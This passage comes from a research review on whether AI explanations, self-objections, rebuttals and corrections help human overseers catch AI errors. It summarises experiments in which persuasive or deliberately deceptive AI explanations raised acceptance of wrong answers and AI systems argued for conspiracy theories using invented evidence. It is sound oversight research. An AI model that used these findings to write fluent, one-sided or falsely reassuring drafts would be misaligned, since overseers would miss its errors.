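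A direct test would use tasks in which the system tends to make a known mistake, such as overlooking the policy's definition on page nine. If the draft does not mention the definition, researchers could search the system's working for it, then show the same model the draft as someone else's work. Finding the definition in the working would show that the system had identified the problem but left it out of the draft. If the model pointed out the omission only when the draft was presented as someone else's, it was able to identify the problem but had not done so in its own answer. When the draft does mention the definition, people with the policy open could judge whether the reply is sound.

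## Do one-sided AI explanations make readers miss errors?

One-sided AI explanations usually lead people to accept more answers, including more wrong ones. In three experiments that allow the comparison, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Explanations can also help people catch errors, but mainly when the explanation makes an error easy to see.

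Any test of self-objections should therefore use a one-sided explanation as its baseline. If researchers compared a draft containing a rebutted self-objection with an answer that had no explanation, overseers might miss more errors in the draft just because it included an explanation.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated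 from the average agreement rates.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discernment d′ | Threshold c | Had a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 65% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 28% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 47% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 26% |

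Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its correct ones. Explanations mainly lowered the acceptance threshold, while sources improved discernment and hardly changed the threshold. Adding an explanation cancelled most of the protection that the sources gave, since people who got both accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they got the answer alone.

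The last column shows the largest change. Participants could write down a question to ask Theta next, and explanations more than halved the share who did, even when the answer was wrong. Wanting to ask a question is only a rough sign of scrutiny, since a curious reader may ask one without doubting the answer. But an overseer with no further questions is unlikely to look for page nine of the policy.

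Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, which limited how much the sources could help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in the AI-generated text and only on particular questions, so differences between the questions could explain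 some of the gap.

### Making an explanation more persuasive

Explanations might do more harm when readers cannot check the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this by giving high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. With 25 people in each group, the 4-point rise could easily be due to chance.

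Other participants saw the AI system's full working. Palod and colleagues conclude that this also made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, but in their figures, acceptance of correct answers rose to 75% while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. One reason may be that the working was sometimes messy, a warning that a polished explanation could hide. When people found the working unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers. They judged 67% of answers correctly in these cases, compared with 56% when they found the working helpful.

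Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanation was meant to be. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

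People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, explanations in some conditions increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Marusich and colleagues interpret this as a loss of discernment.

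The evidence for that loss is weak, because a relaxed threshold would be enough to explain the results, including the flat accuracy. Following a mostly correct system more often should raise accuracy, but perhaps only slightly. If people followed both correct and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

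*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations designed to support wrong answers. The 589 participants rated how true news headlines were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label of "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a much older model than those in use now.

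Correct labels made beliefs more accurate, with or without an explanation. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation made both effects over 40% larger, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Explanations for wrong labels also changed beliefs more than explanations for correct ones. People who had already judged a headline correctly had less reason to change their rating when the system agreed with them, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the false explanations were better arguments. Participants found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. But checking the logic alone won't expose a valid argument that starts from a false premise, such as the bad reply about the neighbour.

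### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

Knowing the subject should make it easier to reject a false premise. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for that version.

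The members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They made each decision with and without help from an AI system that classified 10 of the 12 correctly. The table shows how much the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the AI system provided | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 |
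| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare diagnosis, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the system was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the explanation does more good than harm when the system is right more than 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 4.8 is about the same as 0.42 × 6.5. If following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the system has to be right at least 84% of the time. The system in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so whether its explanations did more good than harm depends on how much worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject correct advice.

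When the diagnosis was wrong, the written explanations tended to describe ambiguous features as signs of it. They rarely invented symptoms. One explanation supported a false diagnosis of melanoma by saying the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match. A lay reader who looks back at the photograph may well see the mismatch, so a quick check could make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

The doctors had the harder task of naming the condition in a photograph without a list of options. A bare diagnosis from the AI system raised the share of correct first guesses by about 26 points and a diagnosis with a written explanation raised it by 18, but the difference between the two was not significant. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind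 and check the AI system against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Without help, the doctors' first guess was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would have looked unaffected. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the system was right. That fits the idea that expertise protects people, but students who couldn't recognise the conditions would show the same pattern even if they trusted the system no more than the doctors did.

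The order also mattered. The share of doctors who were right only when the system was right was 19 points higher if they saw its diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis. An overseer in the claims office also sees the system's conclusion before forming their own, because the draft already contains it.

### Which flaws people notice

These experiments all measured whether people accepted an answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people noticed flaws in the reasoning behind it in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the system's reasoning. The researchers had inserted a flaw into the reasoning in some cases and left it sound in others. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated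 their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Said that it contained an error | Average agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.21 |
| Important step left out | 39% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 |

People missed about a third of the contradictions and invented details and six in ten omissions, even though the question told them to look for errors. Unlike the other errors, an omission isn't on the page, so readers have to think of what is missing. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, so not every missed omission was necessarily a failure of scrutiny.

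People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement made people look less carefully. Noticing a flaw could instead have given people a reason to disagree. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw had an average agreement of 4.08, close to the 4.21 among people who saw sound reasoning. Those who noticed the flaw averaged 3.30.

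Wording also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so 47% of the time when the reasoning had a neutral tone and 41% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". These averages are so low that they appear to include responses to sound reasoning, so part of the drop may have been in false alarms. The confident tone did not make participants agree more with the verdict, so an experiment that measured only agreement would have missed its effect on scrutiny.

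### When explanations help people catch errors

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the clearest case of explanations reducing overreliance. In the first experiment, with 340 people, participants who saw only the AI system's answer accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. An explanation that highlighted the route reduced this overreliance in the hardest mazes.

But the design guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall. Errors in written explanations often have no such visible sign. A language model can write a consistent case for the wrong answer, as GPT-3 did for the false headlines. The explanation about Brazil came closer to having a visible sign because it contradicted itself, but readers had to compare two numbers to notice.

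In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions when they help people verify the answer. They add that explanations can also raise accuracy just by increasing trust. If the AI system is better at the task than the person, anything that makes the person trust it more will improve the average result, whether or not they catch any of its errors.

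In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI system's help. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless lesions, was 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Performance improved for 34 of them and got worse for 20. Specialists can compare an explanation with what they see in the image, so they may well have caught more of the system's errors, but they could also have improved by following more of its correct advice.

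Explanations are most likely to help readers catch errors when a wrong answer leaves a visible fault in the explanation, finding that fault takes less work than doing the task, and the reader knows enough to recognise it. They are most likely to make readers miss errors when the argument is fluent and consistent, the flaw is an omission, and the reader has no opinion or evidence of their own.

The one-sided draft about the burst pipe has features of both kinds. It omits the rule on empty homes, and the overseer would have to read the policy to find it. But the overseer has the policy, unlike the people who judged exam answers they couldn't check, and may know the usual exclusions from earlier claims. A draft that quoted the definition on page nine beside the dates of the homeowner's trip would make the conflict much easier to see. The company could ask for that kind of explanation without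 asking the system to object to its own answer.

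## What happens when the same AI also argues against its answer?

Readers often accept fewer wrong answers when an AI system also argues against its answer and doesn't rebut the objection. In some experiments they also rejected more correct answers, so their decisions were no better overall. All of this evidence concerns unrebutted objections, or arguments for two answers shown side by side. No published experiment appears to have compared rebutted with unrebutted self-objections and counted the errors readers missed, so we have to infer the rebuttal's effect.

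### A case for each answer

The simplest way to make one AI system argue both sides is to ask it to argue for each possible answer. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations for a system's two most likely answers instead of only its first choice. In a 2023 study of fact-checking, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that contrastive explanations in the two studies reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

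Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends, as with any change in the acceptance threshold, on how many answers are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20% of the insurance company's drafts are wrong, and accepting a wrong draft is as bad as rejecting a correct one, an objection does more good than harm only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong drafts by more than four times as many percentage points as the rate for correct ones.

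Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant helped by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about it and giving a verdict. The researchers compared nine versions of this help with no help, using about 72 people for each. Their main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. The assistant judged only about 60% of these correctly, compared with 69% for people without help.

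People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71% without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Another group saw two such outputs from the same assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This group did no worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong, but no better when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the two arguments.

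Part of the reason may be that the two outputs cancelled each other out. A draft with a self-objection still recommends an answer, but these readers could not tell which of the two verdicts was the assistant's actual answer, so they lost whatever information that answer carried. Only one version raised accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. It gave people search results and quotations, with no argument or verdict. With that version, people were right 79% of the time when the assistant was right and 64% when it was wrong, compared with 71% and 62% for people without help.

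When a system ranks its answers, readers may not seriously consider the second one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model was relatively unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first answer was right, but only by 5.3 when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

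Xu, Dahmani and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as overreliance. But on questions the model got wrong, people did no worse than without help, whereas people given one-sided help in the fact-checking study did worse. The second answer may have protected people here, but we cannot tell because no group saw the first answer alone. The researchers also found in individual responses that people fixed on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. An AI's objection to its own recommendation usually comes second too, so people may also discount it.

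### A verdict beside the evidence against it

In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All of them saw a model's verdicts on 20 reviews, and 8 of those verdicts were wrong. One group also saw highlighted words that supported the verdict, while another saw the words for and against it, in two colours. A third group saw the supporting words along with a second model's opposite verdict and its evidence.

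People who saw one model's evidence on both sides accepted significantly more of its wrong verdicts than people who saw a second model disagree. This might be because the first model kept its verdict despite the contrary words, which implies that those words had been taken into account and were too weak to change it. If readers took it that way, the display worked rather like a rebuttal that gives no reason. The contrary evidence was also hard to use. Several participants said the colours helped them see how many words of each type there were. But a count of suspicious words gives a reader nothing specific to check, while the insurance draft's point about the empty house at least names a rule and a date.

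Reingold and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the groups. They take this as a sign that disagreement reduces overreliance without harming decisions. But if accuracy really stayed the same, people must have rejected as many additional correct verdicts as additional wrong ones.

### Arguments for and against a known favourite

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested opposing arguments on people who could also find out which answer the AI system preferred. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The system was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The researchers had asked it every question beforehand and chose each participant's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

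Participants first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be correct. Half of them then read two arguments from a language model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, for a median of about seven minutes per question, and could revise their answer. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking about each option separately. Most of the paper implies that GPT-3.5 also wrote the two arguments, but one passage names the stronger GPT-4.

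| | Read arguments for both answers | Did not read them |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the model's guess (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The log-odds of a probability P are ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), so 50% has log-odds of 0. Someone who started at 50% would give the model's guess a 74% chance of being right after a move of 1.07, and an 83% chance after a move of 1.60. The arguments made people noticeably harder to persuade, though most still moved towards the model's guess.

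Reading the arguments did not make people significantly more accurate overall. The model alone scored 75%. People who had read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, while people who had not read them did significantly worse than the model. These comparisons with the model do not show that the arguments helped, and a direct comparison of how much the two groups improved found no significant difference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report the same accuracies in the shorter version they presented at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, and describe the experiment there as preliminary.

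However, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. These questions made up a quarter of the total, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the four-point gap in overall accuracy would correspond to a 16-point gap on these. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It is still the most direct sign that an unrebutted case against an AI system's answer can help people miss fewer errors.

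The arguments may have done this by making people more cautious in general. Across both groups, people moved less towards wrong guesses (0.80) than towards right ones (1.51). From a starting point of 50%, those moves lead to 69% and 82%. A little extra caution is more likely to change someone's answer at 69% than at 82%, so it could prevent errors while losing few correct answers. Recchia and colleagues also tested whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right and wrong guesses. They found no significant effect, as we would expect if people became more cautious but no better at telling right guesses from wrong ones.

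General caution would also explain the worse Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true. In one common version, which adds up the squared differences for both answers, someone who always gives the model's guess an 80% chance scores 0.38 when the model is right three times in four, and someone who always gives it 60% scores 0.42. The second person is too doubtful of a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues offer much the same explanation and warn that the result might differ with a less reliable model. A company that mostly fears missed errors might accept the poorer calibration.

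Even with this help, people missed most of the errors. The model's guess was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and people ended up with the right answer in only 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. The remaining 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. People therefore caught about one in five of the model's wrong guesses by questioning it. Many of them relied on contradictions, which a model that was wrong but consistent would not produce.

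### Questions about its own answer

A system can also object by listing what a reader should check. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their second, larger experiment, which gave people internet access and more time. Their 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and its argument for that answer, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. This arrangement is called open consultancy because the AI system argues for the answer it chose.

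Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of the two words on which the options differed. In effect, GPT-4 raised several objections to its own answer as questions, gave each a priority, and did not rebut them.

People who received the lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did significantly worse. The researchers then improved the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers, and the disadvantage disappeared among the remaining 39.

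When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists in each subject judged that at least one of the six questions on its list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But often fewer than half of the questions were likely to help, and readers had no way of knowing which. The priorities GPT-4 assigned to the questions could also mislead readers. In the Lojban example, it gave one question only medium priority because "the AI assistant seems confident about this". Ranking questions by the system's confidence steers readers away from the errors it is most confident about.

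In both groups, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. An overseer at the insurance company could have the same experience if a draft listed the plumber's date, the premiums and the policy number as points to verify. All three would turn out to be correct, and the overseer would feel they had checked the draft thoroughly even though they hadn't read page nine. Twenty minutes of checking would count as high effort in any measure of scrutiny, so effort alone is a poor sign that a self-objection has worked.

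### Objections for readers who trust the system too much

Objections seem to work best when they reach people who need them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested the hypothesis that giving people reasons why a prediction might be wrong keeps them from accepting it too easily. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants made a decision alone, saw a simulated AI system's advice and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

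When the doctors' trust in the system was high, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. In one version of the experiment, participants whose trust had risen above 8 saw a short counter-explanation with the next piece of advice. It gave one or two reasons, in hedged language, why the advice might be wrong, but the system neither withdrew the advice nor rebutted the objection. A diagnosis of bronchitis, for instance, might come with reasons for it, followed by a remark that another condition was possible.

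Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where a person's trust was high and their first decision differed from the advice. In these cases, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20%. They report how often people rejected correct advice only as part of a sum with overreliance, which fell by 19% to 36%. Since the sum fell by as much as 36% and overreliance by at most 23%, people must also have rejected correct advice less often in at least one of the tasks. This is a better result than that of contrastive explanations, which reduced one kind of mistake but increased another.

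Ordinary self-objections may not help as much. Each condition had only 20 or 30 people, and they received feedback after every problem, whereas an overseer at the insurance company might never learn that a payment was wrong. Slowing people down may also explain some of the benefit. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause before people could make a final decision reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without an objection.

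The benefits were smaller for participants who saw a counter-explanation with every piece of advice, and this is the most important limitation for AI drafts. When the simulated system was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading objections closely when they always appear. An AI system that attaches an objection to every draft is closer to this condition than to the successful one.

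The researchers also tested a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. The model answered each question ten times, and its most frequent answer became its advice. When a participant's trust was high, they also saw the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. At high trust, overreliance was 42%, compared with 56% for people who received the advice without this adjustment.

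This procedure shows the reader an objection only when the ten attempts disagree, so an objection means that the model was divided. Readers can't infer this from an objection if the system has learned to write one regardless of its doubts.

### Hedges, balanced corrections and visible self-checks

An AI system can also express doubt with a general hedge, such as a confidence score, but numbers seem to be an unreliable way to do this. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the assistant's verdict with a confidence label such as "low (65%)" still did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse, although this does not prove that adding the number made things worse. The assistant's confidence was fairly accurate, so the people who saw it had good information but did not use it well.

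Jain and colleagues, citing work by Kim and colleagues, suggest that expressing uncertainty in words may be more effective than using numbers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which wrong answers came with uncertainty expressed either in the first person or impersonally. The counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* also used phrases such as "it may be that", but each phrase introduced a specific alternative, so the success of those explanations is not evidence that "I may be wrong" would work too.

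Research on chatbots that correct misinformation is closer to the older persuasion studies. Ou, Ho and Wijaya (2025), in *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, varied how expert a chatbot appeared and whether its corrections were one-sided or two-sided. People found two-sided corrections more credible when the chatbot appeared more expert. Credibility helped explain their attitudes to cultivated meat and willingness to eat it.

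In their abstract, Ou and colleagues call the corrections two-sided but don't say whether the chatbot refuted the opposing points or only mentioned them, so the result cannot count as evidence about rebutted self-objections. It does suggest that the effect of balance depends on who seems to be offering it. If an insurance company tells staff that its system specialises in property claims, the system's balanced drafts might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But the experiment measured credibility and attitudes towards a food, and participants were not asked to catch the chatbot's errors.

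Reasoning models often challenge an answer in their visible reasoning and then return to it, which is much more like a rebutted self-objection. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people three reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1, either as plain text or as one of two interactive diagrams. Checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in one record and 88% in another.

In interviews, some participants said the repeated checks and hesitations made them more doubtful. Most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood how the model had reached it. Many were struck by how repetitive the checking was, and one pointed out that the model had solved all three problems before most of the checking began. People may therefore see a long series of self-checks as diligence, a sign of trouble or padding, but a study of 18 people cannot show which reaction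 is most common.

The study also cannot show whether any of these reactions helps people catch errors, because the questions were easy and 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged the model's answer correctly in every format. The doubtful readers were not necessarily better overseers. Kang and colleagues found that models mostly confirm their first answers when they reconsider them, so the length of the checking is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. A reader who distrusted every hesitation would reject many correct answers.

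### What a rebuttal might change

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment gives a partial clue to what happens when a system defends its answer after an objection. Participants who read opposing arguments before talking to the model moved less towards its guess, even though the model could then make its case at length. The conversation therefore did not cancel the arguments' effect. But the model was not shown the arguments and would have answered them only if a participant brought them up. A reply written specifically to rebut an objection could do more to reduce its effect.

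A rebuttal could also help. If an unrebutted objection makes readers reject correct answers, a sound reply should lead them to accept some of those answers. The insurance company could then make better decisions overall, even if the reply also let through a few more errors. So it is not enough to know that readers miss more errors when the objection is rebutted than when it stands alone, because they might still miss fewer than if the system had never raised it.

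An experiment would need one-sided drafts as well as the two kinds of self-objection. The invented figures below illustrate why, using the share of wrong drafts that overseers accept.

| Effect of the reply | One-sided draft | Unrebutted objection | Rebutted objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes part of the doubt | 40% | 30% | 34% |
| Removes all of the doubt | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Reassures readers further | 40% | 30% | 46% |

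In every row, people miss more errors when the system answers its own objection than when it leaves the objection unanswered. Only the last row shows less scrutiny with an answered objection than with an ordinary one-sided draft. The first row would mean that an answered objection still helps readers catch errors, though less than an unanswered one does.

Existing evidence points in both directions. The persistence of the opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' experiment supports the first row. O'Keefe's finding that refuting objections makes messages slightly more persuasive on average gives some support to the last row, as do the experiments in which a two-sided format made shoppers more certain, but those studies did not ask people to catch errors. A convincing reply seems likely to undo at least part of the protection that the objection provided, since it is meant to remove the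 reader's reason for doubt. Whether it goes further is an open question, and the answer probably differs between readers who can check the reply and those who cannot.

The researchers would also need to put some errors in the replies and others elsewhere in the drafts, because the inoculation studies suggest that even a sound reply could make readers less receptive to unrelated objections.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 30%, the researchers would need about 350 judgments of wrong drafts for each version. They would need about 1,060 to detect the smaller difference between 40% and 46%. If every overseer judged four wrong drafts, that would take at least 265 people for each version, and probably more, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike. Recchia and colleagues had 192 judgments of wrong guesses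 in total, half from people who had read both arguments.

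## Can a warning or a later correction undo what an AI has argued?

An explicit correction soon afterward can undo the effect of an AI system's argument, and a warning beforehand can weaken it. This is more hopeful than the inoculation studies, which suggest that a belief formed through answered objections will resist correction. But none of the AI experiments in this section compared a message that answered objections with a one-sided message for the same conclusion. They show how firmly people hold beliefs that an AI system has given them, and offer only indirect evidence on whether answering objections makes those beliefs firmer.

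### Corrections after a conversation

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI system instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the system was also allowed to invent evidence.

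The researchers corrected everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory. These participants first read that the AI system might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second AI system, which had the full transcript and was instructed to rebut each false claim. The table shows how far average belief had moved from its starting point in the first two experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

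| | GPT-4o without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After a case against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| After a case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After a case for the theory and a correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The correction more than reversed the effect. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it, and 10% sure after the correction. In the atomic bomb experiment, by contrast, most of the two-sided programme's effect remained after the counterpropaganda.

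The starting point may be the wrong comparison, though. People who heard only the case against a theory ended about 12 points below where they began, while those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended 3 to 6 points below. The case for the theory may therefore have had a lasting effect of 6 to 10 points. Or the correction may have been less persuasive because it had to rebut particular claims, whereas the case against the theory could use any argument. A group that heard the correction without first hearing the case for the theory would have settled this.

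The correction also had the advantage that participants learned the first AI system had probably misled them, which discredits the system as well as its arguments. An overseer's colleague who points to page nine of the policy shows only that one reply is wrong, and the overseer can go on trusting the rest of the draft. The correction also came within minutes, while an electricity bill might arrive a week after the company has paid.

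Correcting false claims works less well when an argument misleads with true ones. In the third experiment, GPT-4o had to use only accurate information, and about 6% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were false, compared with 23% in the second. It still raised belief by 4.6 points, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. The reply about the neighbour misleads in a similar way. Its dates are right and only its conclusion is wrong, so someone who checked only the dates would find nothing to correct.

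The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. This time, the people who had heard a case against a theory also went through the corrective conversation, and they kept their new doubts. The correcting model had no instructions to defend the conspiracy theory, so the experiment did not test whether people who accept good corrections would also reject bad ones.

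Trust in AI rose whichever side the system argued. In the first experiment, it rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard a case for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard a case against one. The difference was no longer significant in the second experiment. One passage on the pooled results of all four experiments reports a larger rise among those who heard the case against, which contradicts the paper's abstract. Participants gave these ratings before the correction, so we don't know how much of the increase remained afterward.

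Many of these conversations probably included answered objections, because participants could voice their doubts and the AI system could reply. But Costello and colleagues did not vary whether objections were answered. They could do so by having the system give one group only supporting evidence, and give a second group the same kind of evidence while also raising and rebutting objections. Both groups would then get the same correction. If answered objections create resistance, the second group should end up further from the corrected view, even if both groups believed the theory equally strongly before the correction.

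### Election rumours and AI-written prebunking

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested the reverse order, showing people the refutation before the false claims. They surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote material refuting rumours either about votes by non-citizens or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Some participants read this material as articles, and others discussed it with a chatbot. A comparison group received AI-written material on unrelated voting topics. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours.

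About a week after the election, 4,385 participants answered the questions again. The table shows the difference the refutations made, measured on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Immediately | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the refuted rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

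About three-fifths of the effect on the refuted rumours remained at the second survey. The gain in election confidence had faded, perhaps because the outcome of the vote changed how much each party's supporters trusted the count.

Chatbots had no clear advantage over articles. In an analysis with few statistical adjustments, articles lowered belief in the refuted rumours by 0.66 points and chatbots by 0.29. After the election the figures were 0.48 and 0.16. These gaps could be due to chance, because only 624 people were in the article groups. Chatbots may also have done worse because 31% of the people assigned to a chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Chatbots had a larger estimated effect than articles on confidence in the national vote count, but this difference could also be due to chance.

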